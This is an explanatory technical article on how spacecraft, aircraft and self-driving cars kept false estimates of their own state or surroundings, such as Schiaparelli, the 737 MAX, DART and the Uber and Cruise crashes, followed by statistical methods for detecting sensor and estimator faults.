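
When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its gyroscopes could measure, and the measuring unit set a flag to show that it had reached its limit. While the flag was set, the navigation software calculated the lander's attitude as if it were turning constantly in one direction at the maximum measurable rate. The lander was actually swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. By the time the flag cleared, the attitude estimate was wrong by about 165°, showing the lander as almost upside down.

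Engineers had believed the flag would stay set for only 15 milliseconds. Nobody had measured this when the unit was delivered or tested the unit's behaviour at the limit afterwards. Pre-flight simulations had produced swings faster than 150° per second. At that rate, a lander turns about 2° in 15 milliseconds but needs more than a second to turn 165°.

The swinging soon died down, and Schiaparelli descended normally under its parachute. About a minute after the parachute opened, the radar switched on and correctly measured the distance to the ground. To convert this distance into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. The estimated angle was 165°, which has a cosine of −0.97, so a true distance of 3.7 km would give an altitude of −3.6 km.

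The software compared the radar with the inertial estimate, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any mismatch would be caused by the radar, but also that the lander could not land without it, so they had the software use the radar anyway after a time limit. The software did this while keeping its false attitude estimate. It had no rule that an altitude below ground was impossible, or that a lander that was upside down could not receive radar echoes from the surface.

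Because the estimated altitude was negative, the lander's software treated the conditions for landing as already met. The lander dropped its parachute and fired its thrusters, which were to stay on until its energy, calculated from speed and altitude, fell below a set level. The large negative altitude put the calculated energy below that level immediately. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

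This accident complicates the advice to trust the sensors. The software first went wrong by treating the output of a gyroscope at its limit as a valid measurement. It later accepted a correct radar reading too, but this did not help because it interpreted the reading using the false attitude. Tolker-Nielsen writes that the software could instead have used the radar to work out the lander's tilt, and that a soft landing might still have been possible.

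### The 737 MAX: one sensor and repeated commands

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8, Lion Air flight 610, crashed into the sea off Java. Its angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose, measured the angle at which air met the wing. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle became high during manual flight with the flaps up. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to do this.

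MCAS took the angle from only one of the two sensors. On Lion Air 610 that sensor read too high, and the other sensor contradicted it by about 21° from the take-off run to the end of the recording. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, shows how this one wrong value led to repeated nose-down commands. The pilots could stop MCAS by pressing the electric stabiliser trim switches on their control columns, but this also reset it. If the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

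MCAS activated more than 20 times in just over six minutes. The captain countered most of these commands with enough trim to keep the aircraft under control, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The stabiliser moved step by step towards full nose-down. Near the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force but could not hold altitude.

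On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupts automatic nose-down trim. Boeing changed this for MCAS, which had to be able to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling it up. The pilots' resistance therefore did not permanently stop MCAS or trigger a check of its data.

Boeing required the aircraft to alert the crew whenever its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10° or more for ten seconds. The delivered software showed this alert only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had bought it, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the software error in 2017, judged that the missing alert did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

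Boeing had also considered repeated MCAS activation during development and rated it no worse than a single activation, because it assumed pilots would trim the aircraft back each time. It tested an unwanted MCAS command in the simulator only up to 0.6° of stabiliser movement, although the function could command 2.5° at low speed. It did not simulate a false sensor reading, which sets off several other warnings at once and makes the fault harder for a crew to recognise.

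A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Flight Safety Foundation (2019), citing the preliminary investigation, reports that the left sensor's reading had reached 74.5° while the right sensor's was 15.3°.

The US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed the aircraft after the accidents. FAA (2022) lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. According to an FAA passage quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, the redesigned software compares both sensors to detect a failed one. According to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, MCAS no longer acts if the two readings differ by more than 5.5°, and it can push the nose down only once per event. Boeing thus added a gate to a function that had accepted a bad reading, although this gate compares the sensors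 with each other instead of with the software's own estimate.

A second instrument helps only if the software compares it properly with the first. In 2017 the U.S. Air Force lost a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed aircraft, over California. One of its two active navigation units began to produce false data, and the navigation system did not detect the error. The aircraft rolled almost upside down, dived and broke up.

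### DART: starting again from a biased measurement

A machine that discards a bad estimate can replace it with another bad one. In April 2005 NASA launched DART to approach an old communications satellite, MUBLCOM, without human help. DART could not receive commands from the ground, so controllers who noticed navigation problems early in the flight could not correct them.

NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains the fault. DART's software compared its estimated position with measurements from satellite navigation. If the two differed too much, the software reset itself, discarding the estimate and starting again from the primary receiver's measurements. But that receiver's velocity measurement was always wrong by about 0.6 m/s, so the new estimate began with the same error, drifted away from the measured position and triggered another reset. This happened about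 every three minutes throughout the mission. An uncorrected velocity error of 0.6 m/s adds about 108 m to the position error in three minutes.

The filter should have been able to correct the velocity between resets. But late in development, the team had lowered the filter's gain, which gave measurements less weight, and had not tested the change properly. When investigators reran pre-flight test data with the original gain, the cycle of resets stopped. The team had also known about the velocity bias but never installed the software fix, and its simulator modeled the receiver as perfect. Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told SpaceNews that the bias would have been harmless if the designers had allowed for it. He also said that US export controls had made it hard for DART's builder to talk freely with the receiver's British supplier.

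DART carried a better instrument for close range, a laser sensor that could measure the distance to MUBLCOM directly. At first the software used it only for direction. The sensor's distance measurements would switch on only when DART passed through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 m, 200 m behind MUBLCOM. Because DART was navigating on a faulty estimate, it missed the sphere by less than 2 m, and the software never received the distance measurements that could have corrected the estimate.

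The sensor kept DART pointed accurately at MUBLCOM, but DART's software had no reliable estimate of the distance between them. When the two collided at 1.5 m/s, about 11 hours into the mission, the software estimated that DART was 130 m away and retreating at 0.3 m/s. DART's collision-avoidance function had activated 83 seconds before the collision but could do little, because it used the same estimate. Shortly after the collision, DART ended its mission because it calculated that it was nearly out of fuel, although about 30% remained.

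### Gates and the faults their designers expected

On Hitomi, HAKUTO-R and Schiaparelli, the software correctly detected that a measurement and an estimate disagreed, but it treated the measurement as wrong because its designers had prepared for a broken sensor and not for a wrong estimate. A more sensitive test for disagreement would not have saved any of the three. DART's software treated its estimate as wrong and replaced it with a measurement, but had no way to detect that the measurement was biased.

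Wider gates would have helped in only some of these cases. With a limit of 5° instead of 1°, Hitomi's star readings would have stayed acceptable for almost 14 minutes, long enough for the tracker to recover. HAKUTO-R's gate would have had to admit a sudden jump of about 3 km, and a gate that wide offers little protection against a faulty altimeter near the ground. It would have been better to account for the cliff in the software, so that it accepted the jump.

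The accidents are also evidence against backup checks that depend on the estimate they are supposed to check. Hitomi's calculated Sun direction and DART's collision avoidance both failed for this reason. Each spacecraft carried an instrument that could have provided an independent check, but the design kept its data out of the decision.

A time limit on rejecting sensor data, which Hitomi lacked, is not enough either. Schiaparelli's software stopped rejecting the radar data after five seconds, but it had no procedure for working out which of the two inputs was wrong, so it combined them.

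### How common are such failures?

These accidents show that persistent false beliefs can destroy well-funded machines, but not how often this happens. Investigators study crashes, but few people study the flights on which a gate discarded a bad reading and nothing else happened, so no one can tell whether gates have caused more losses than they have prevented. Carpenter and D'Souza report no failure attributed to an extended Kalman filter on NASA's crewed missions, which suggests that losses are rare there. This is weak evidence about uncrewed landers, which have nobody on board to override a gate.

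Hitomi provides a rare count of near misses. JAXA found that the satellite had survived 19 earlier disturbances of its star trackers after launch, 15 of them brief losses of tracking. If each of the 20 disturbances had carried the same independent risk of losing the satellite, a first loss on the twentieth would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a risk anywhere from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 6. Even this range probably oversimplifies the risk, because the danger depended on whether a disturbance came just after a filter reset.

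Counting accidents also underestimates how often vehicles hold false beliefs, because most of these losses needed a second fault. With correct thruster settings, Hitomi's safe mode would probably have recovered the satellite, and the rejected star readings might have been logged as a minor problem. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight faced the same repeated MCAS commands. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. KNKT also counted 25 cases in 17 years in which a 737's stall warning activated during or shortly after take-off, and argued that these cases should have led Boeing to examine sensor failures.

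A successful outcome can hide the weakness. Tolker-Nielsen writes that if Schiaparelli's flag had lasted only the expected 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have found the other faults. The software would still have had no rule against a negative altitude, and ESA was already preparing its next Mars landing for 2020.

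## What happened when self-driving cars misread the road?

A spacecraft mostly has to estimate its own position, speed and attitude, but a self-driving car also has to identify the objects around it and predict where they will be in a few seconds. In Tempe, San Francisco and Phoenix, cars driving themselves hit people or vehicles that their sensors had already detected. In each case the software wrongly estimated where the person or vehicle was or where it was going, and later readings did not correct the error in time.

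### Tempe: each new label erased the past

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 45 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software predicted movement. The software labelled every object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". For most labels it also assigned a goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. It then combined the goal with the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) to predict a path.

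Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. It also gave no goal to an object labeled "other". The software assumed that such an object would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 m away. The later labels in the table come from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

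| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
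| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software changed the woman's label too readily, more than half a dozen times. Yet for four seconds it kept wrongly predicting that she would stay out of the car's path, and the decision to brake depended on that prediction.

She was walking across the road towards the car's lane. The software had to compare her positions over time to detect this, but each time it gave her a new label, it had only one position to use. At the first lidar detection it could not determine her velocity, but it predicted that she would stay put, in effect treating the unknown velocity as zero.

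When the software kept a label long enough to build up some history, the goal it assumed led to a different mistake. At 3.9 seconds, it had used the label "vehicle" for 0.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves about 40 cm in that time, which is weak evidence against the assumption that vehicles follow their lanes.

Each time Uber's software changed the label, it effectively reset. It restarted from a definite but wrong prediction, whereas a Kalman filter can restart with a wide uncertainty. Like DART's software, it also reset so often that it had little time to recover.

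Keeping the same label might not have saved her. If the software had kept classifying her as a "vehicle" or "bicycle", it would have retained the history of her movement, but it would also have kept predicting that she would follow the lane. If it had classified her as a "pedestrian", it could have used her observed speed to predict that she would cross, but it never did. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, because the designers had not allowed for people who cross elsewhere.

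### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the woman as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right around her. Three tenths of a second later, it predicted that she would be fully in the car's lane, and there was no longer room to steer around her.

The software then began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took over, it held back braking while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Like an innovation gate, the delay reduced the harm from false detections but slowed the response to real ones. The operator got no alert when the delay began, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

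Even after that second, the car did not brake hard. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and, in an emergency, let the system brake that hard only if doing so would prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. Otherwise the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone for much of the approach, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

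A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds shows how each rule affected the impact speed. When action suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and needed at least 27 m to stop at 7 m/s². Immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With the higher limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

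The false prediction did more harm. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was still about 48 m from the point of collision, and it could have stopped in about 42 m within Uber's original limits. If the software had correctly predicted the pedestrian's path at that point and braked at once, the car would probably not have hit her.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could have served as an independent check. Uber's system switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. The NTSB concluded that this had removed a layer of protection. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to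 avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The company also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce harm, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 m and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

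This result does not show how much the retained history helped, because the new version also classified her correctly and contained other changes. Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

### San Francisco: a collision on the wrong side of the car

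On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

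Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and released the firm's analysis with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). After an impact, the car's software estimated how severe it was and where on the car it occurred, and chose a response to match. The software classed this impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. Pulling over gets a car out of traffic, but it is dangerous if someone is underneath.

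The software located the impact by looking up where its tracking system had placed the object just before contact. Tracking had become intermittent within a second of the first collision. By the time the robotaxi reached the woman, its lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The stored track did not match her real position, so the software placed the impact at the car's side.

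This time the software was wrong about where she was. Its label for her made no difference, because it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person when choosing how to respond to a collision.

Several of the car's own systems had evidence against the side collision or against moving off, as Exponent's timeline shows.

| Seconds after impact | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Something occupied the space in front of the car | The car braked and steered slightly to the right |
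| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her | The anti-lock brakes activated |
| 0 to 8.8 | A side camera showed her feet and lower legs | The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them |
| 3.8 | Her body resisted the car's motion | Traction control activated |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others | The software ordered a stop |

Just before impact, one part of the software was braking for an object in front of the car. Moments later, another part classified the collision as a side impact. The anti-lock brakes and traction control reacted to the woman's body as they would to a slippery road. Exponent describes no step at which the software used any of this evidence to recheck that classification, although the blacked-out passages may contain more detail.

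A Cruise robotaxi began tracking a pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her, and kept tracking her until another car struck her a few feet away. It then lost track of her and acted as if nobody was there. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) calls this the "vanishing pedestrian" problem. He argues that after losing track of her, the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

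The car stopped because its software made another wrong diagnosis. Its left rear wheel was spinning on the woman's leg, at a different speed from the other wheels. The software wrongly attributed this to a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to a passage The Autopian quotes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. According to Luu's notes on the same investigation, its programming allowed it to move up to 100 feet, so the mistake cut the dragging short. HAKUTO-R had crashed after its software made the same kind of mistake, treating a healthy sensor as broken.

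A map error also contributed. When the car first stopped, it was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to pull over. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software tried to pull over elsewhere. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was, even though it had wrongly detected a side collision.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the initial impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman only by braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane, and judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points out that the car started braking about half a second later, even though fast reactions are supposed to be an advantage of automated driving. The car had also detected her stopping in the path of the other car but did not treat this as a warning. Neither argument justifies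 the car's second movement. Even Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What the Cruise recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems. For a robotaxi company that owns all its cars, a recall is mainly a formal notice to the regulator, and the repair is a software update. Cruise said the defect could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. It updated the collision detection software and reported that the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Cruise did not explain in the filing whether the new software locates a pedestrian better, uses the camera and wheel data, or stops in more cases.

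Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The San Francisco crash happened after a little more than five million miles of driving, according to Luu. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles would be 39% if the true rate was once in 10 million miles, and 5% if it was once in 100 million. One crash is not enough to determine the rate, but it fits the higher rate better.

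Cruise later closed down. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ended its investigation in January 2025 and noted that none of Cruise's software was still operating on public roads. As a result, no long record of driverless service will show whether the update worked.

### Phoenix: two cars hit the same truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in the centre turn lane of a Phoenix road was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with part of the pickup sticking out into the next traffic lane. A driverless car belonging to Waymo, a robotaxi company, came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty, and nobody was injured.

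Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the company's software to mispredict the pickup's motion. A vehicle normally moves roughly the way it points, and a towed vehicle normally follows the one in front, but this pickup did neither. A likely explanation is that the software relied on one of those patterns and gave too little weight to the pickup's actual movement, much as Uber's software predicted that the woman in Tempe would follow the lane.

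The public evidence for a persistent false belief is weaker here than in Tempe. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) confirms that the pickup stayed at an angle and that both impacts happened at low relative speed. This suggests that the cars closed in slowly and had time for many readings. But Waymo did not publish the path its software predicted, how long the software kept that prediction, or whether it tried to brake. The filing lists the cause of the defect only as "NR", for "not reported".

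The first collision was strong evidence that the prediction was wrong, but a second car in the fleet made the same error minutes later. Waymo did not mention any warning from one car to the other in either of its accounts. It began installing a correction nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While a car waited, the software sometimes classified it as possibly blocking the bus or another such vehicle, and drove it on to clear the road.

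The feature already existed when the problem began with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes misclassified the car as blocking a priority vehicle. A bus with its stop arm out is not about to leave, and the cars had begun to yield, so there was clear evidence that they were not holding up the bus.

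This was at least partly a fault in decision-making. Waymo's correction gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. A corrected car could presumably still believe it was blocking the bus and wait anyway. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The correction may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The available accounts do not show whether these later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones.

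One of two recalls that Waymo filed in November 2026 shows a similar pattern. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. This again suggests that the cars responded correctly at first and then abandoned the response, but it is unclear from the description whether the software misread the officer or overruled a correct reading.

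### Closed freeway lanes and a flooded road

Waymo's cars also entered freeway construction zones. The Washington Times (2026), citing the recall filing, reports that one did so near Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more did on 19 April, all after passing signs about ramp closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

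An incident would involve a persistent false belief only if the car failed to recognise the zone despite the signs and cones. The cause field in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is blank, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the thirteen incidents were of that kind.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways after three of them had driven into construction zones on separate occasions. Days later Waymo filed one of its two November recalls, for cars that may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports no collisions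 or injuries from this fault, and no finished remedy when the recall was filed.

The word "continue" makes a persistent false belief plausible, because a car that stays in a closed lane will usually pass more evidence of the closure. Confirming it would require the logs.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a bad decision based on a correct belief about the water, so this incident differs from the others in this group. Someone watching from the roadside could not have told whether the car had detected the water.

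### What the reporting rules reveal

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. A false belief that doesn't cause a crash can easily go unreported under this rule. Waymo found the first school-bus incident through its own monitoring, and the police discovered others because the cars had broken traffic law. If a car wrongly believes that a lane is open and leaves it before meeting anyone, there may be no record outside the company.

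The Cruise investigation is a rare source of data on pedestrian conflicts that did not end in a crash. Two pedestrian crashes reported under the Order helped prompt it. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) lists 2,759 reports that Cruise identified in its own records, about avoiding pedestrians or about the cars' behaviour after a collision. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and five of those ended in a collision. NHTSA did not sort the conflicts by cause, so it is unclear how many involved misjudgements by the software and how many involved sudden movements by pedestrians.

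Crash reports can also leave out the part that reveals the false belief. The Order requires a description of what happened before and after a crash. Cruise's first report, on the day after the San Francisco crash, did not mention that the car had moved again and dragged the woman, although more than 100 employees already knew. The ten-day report, which a paralegal prepared, also left this out, and Cruise included the dragging only in its 30-day report, as Luu recounts. Anyone who relied on the first two reports would have learned only that the car could not avoid a person thrown into its path.

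Recall numbers are also a poor measure of how often false beliefs persist. Cruise recalled 950 systems after one crash, and Waymo recalled 444 after two. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Cars that run the same software share its defects, so these figures mostly reflect the size of the fleet. To estimate the frequency, researchers would need the number of incidents, the miles driven and the software's predictions at the time. Waymo's filings on the towed pickup, the school buses and the flooded road include neither the mileage nor those predictions.

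## How can a system tell whether its belief or its sensor is wrong?

A large innovation shows only that a reading and a prediction disagree. Hitomi's software wrongly rejected its sensor's readings, while DART's software wrongly accepted readings from its own sensor. To tell whether its belief or its sensor is wrong, a program has to compare how likely the readings it has received would be in each case.

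### Counting rejected readings

Suppose the drone's range finder gives a random spike in 1% of its readings, and there is a 0.1% chance that the height estimate is badly wrong. Either would make the innovation gate reject a reading. After one rejection, the odds are 10 to 1 that the reading was a spike. But the chance of two independent spikes in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, whereas a wrong estimate makes the gate reject every good reading. After two rejections, the odds are therefore 10 to 1 that the estimate is wrong, and after three they are 1,000 to 1.

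A plain gate doesn't count its rejections, so it treats the thousandth like the first. Counting them takes very little computation. The detector in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) changes its label from "healthy" to "suspect" after a set number of failed tests in a row, and to "fault" if the failures continue.

The count stops helping once the sensor can fail permanently. The table adds a 0.2% chance that the range finder is stuck at a wrong value.

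| Rejections in a row | Random spikes | Stuck sensor | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 3% | 65% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 67% | 33% |

From the third rejection on, the odds stay at 2 to 1 that the sensor is stuck, because a stuck sensor and a wrong estimate would both produce an unbroken run of rejections. Only an independent source can distinguish them. If a barometer that is wrong 1% of the time agrees with the range finder, the odds become about 50 to 1 that the estimate is wrong, because a stuck range finder would mean the barometer was wrong too. Hitomi's unused sun sensor could have provided this kind of check.

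Software can detect a completely frozen sensor more easily, because it repeats the same number while a working sensor's readings scatter. For stale camera frames, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends checking time stamps and frame sequences. A badly calibrated sensor's readings still scatter normally, so software has to compare them with those from other sensors to detect the fault.

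### Testing the innovations

Counting rejections uses only whether a reading passed the gate. Statistical tests use the size of the innovation too. For a single quantity, the normalised innovation squared is

NIS = (z − x)² / (P + R)

where z is the reading, x the prediction, and P + R the variance that the innovation should have. For several quantities at once it becomes νᵀS⁻¹ν, with ν the vector of innovations and S its covariance. If the filter's model and settings are right, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution whose average equals the number of quantities measured. For one quantity, 95% of values fall below 3.84. For two, Or gives limits of 5.99 at 95% and 9.21 at 99%. When the drone with process noise flies off the roof, the 10 m jump gives a NIS of about 90.

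Smaller errors can stay below these limits indefinitely. If the drone climbs 5 cm per step while its model assumes a constant height, each prediction is about 0.53 m too low, which is half the innovation's standard deviation. A three-sigma gate passes more than 99% of such readings. Averaging the NIS over 25 readings doesn't help much, since the average rises only from 1 to about 1.2, still below the 95% limit of 1.51.

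Squaring the innovations discards their signs, which hold most of the evidence in this case. An alternative is to divide each innovation by its standard deviation, add up 25 of the results and divide the sum by √25. This value should stay between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time if the filter is working properly, but it averages 2.5 for the climbing drone.

The software for an eel-inspired robot in *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026) treats a high average NIS as a sign of bias and an unusually low one as a sign that the filter overstates its uncertainty. Averaging NIS separately for each sensor can narrow down the cause. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a storm in which the camera's readings keep failing the test while the radar's pass, which points to a problem with the camera. If both began to fail in the same direction,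 the estimate would be more likely to be wrong.

These tests must include the readings that the gate rejected. After the drone flew off the roof, a monitor that received only accepted readings would have had no data. A poor filter can also look healthy in a crowded scene, because the tracker chooses among detections. When it receives two plausible detections and keeps the nearer one, the average NIS falls from 2 to 0.91, by Or's calculation.

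### False alarms against delay

A fixed window of 25 readings is slow for large errors and too short for small ones. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids fixing the window. It keeps a running total C and updates it after each reading:

C = max(0, C + u − k)

Here u is the innovation divided by its standard deviation, and k is half the lean that the engineers want to detect. The test raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. In a healthy filter u averages zero, so C keeps falling back to zero. To detect a lean of one standard deviation, the engineers set k to 0.5, and a lean of that size then raises C by 0.5 per reading on average. A second total can detect leans in the other direction.

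The drone that climbs 10 cm per step produces this kind of lean. The table compares the CUSUM with an alarm that goes off when any single reading is more than three standard deviations too high. The figures are approximate averages for independent, normally distributed innovations. The delay is counted from when the lean has fully developed.

| Test | Readings between false alarms | Readings until detection |
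|---|---|---|
| Single reading above 3 standard deviations | 740 | 44 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 940 | 10 |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | 19,000 | 16 |
| CUSUM, h = 10 | 140,000 | 20 |

At ten readings per second, raising the threshold from 5 to 10 lengthens the average time between false alarms from a minute and a half to almost four hours, and delays detection by one more second. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) states the general rule that, for a threshold of h, the average interval is at least e^h readings. No other test with the same interval between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay, as the statistician Gary Lorden defined it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls his definition pessimistic.

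An alarm still doesn't show whether the belief or the sensor is wrong. A range finder whose readings drift upwards by 10 cm per step would produce the same innovations as a drone climbing at that rate. A constant sensor bias is even harder to find, because the filter moves its estimate towards the biased readings. After 24 readings, the drone's estimate has shifted by 91% of the bias, and the innovations look almost normal again.

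In more complex estimators, an error can go unnoticed in more places. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2026) describes drone software that estimates the biases of its motion sensors along with its position. The software can resolve a conflict in its data by adjusting its bias estimates, which leaves the residuals small but the position wrong.

### How many witnesses are enough?

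With two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong, which is why the redesigned 737 MAX software stops MCAS when its two sensors disagree. With three, it can follow the two that agree. Lanegger and colleagues used this rule to label failures in their flight data. If two estimators gave similar velocities and the third differed from both by more than 0.2 m/s, they labelled the third as faulty. The rule didn't work when more than one estimator drifted, so they labelled those cases by hand.

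A satellite navigation receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out its three coordinates and its clock error. A fifth signal lets it detect that one is bad, and a sixth lets it identify which one. Aviation has used this technique, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), for decades.

Newer versions also calculate how wrong the position could be. They list possible faults, recalculate the position without the suspect satellites, and raise an alert if the result changes too much. Otherwise, they compute a protection level, a distance that the true error should have only a very small probability of exceeding. The vehicle may use the position only if this distance is below its alert limit, the largest error it can tolerate. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) describes how these ideas have spread from aviation to mobile-phone positioning and road vehicles.

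Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, tested such a monitor on two drives in Hong Kong. Every valid protection level was larger than the actual error. But with a horizontal alert limit of 15 m, the position was usable 88% of the time on an open road and only 21% among tall buildings. The researchers also added false errors to the signals:

- Errors of between −80 and +80 m across the GPS satellites raised an alert after six seconds.
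- Errors of +30 m and −30 m on two satellites reached 97% of the alert threshold and went undetected. The position was 9.6 m off, within the protection level of 14.1 m.

The monitor is allowed one dangerous error in ten million evaluations. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two drives can't confirm a rate this low. The drives produced only about 2,550 valid protection levels, many with related errors.

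### When the witnesses share a fault

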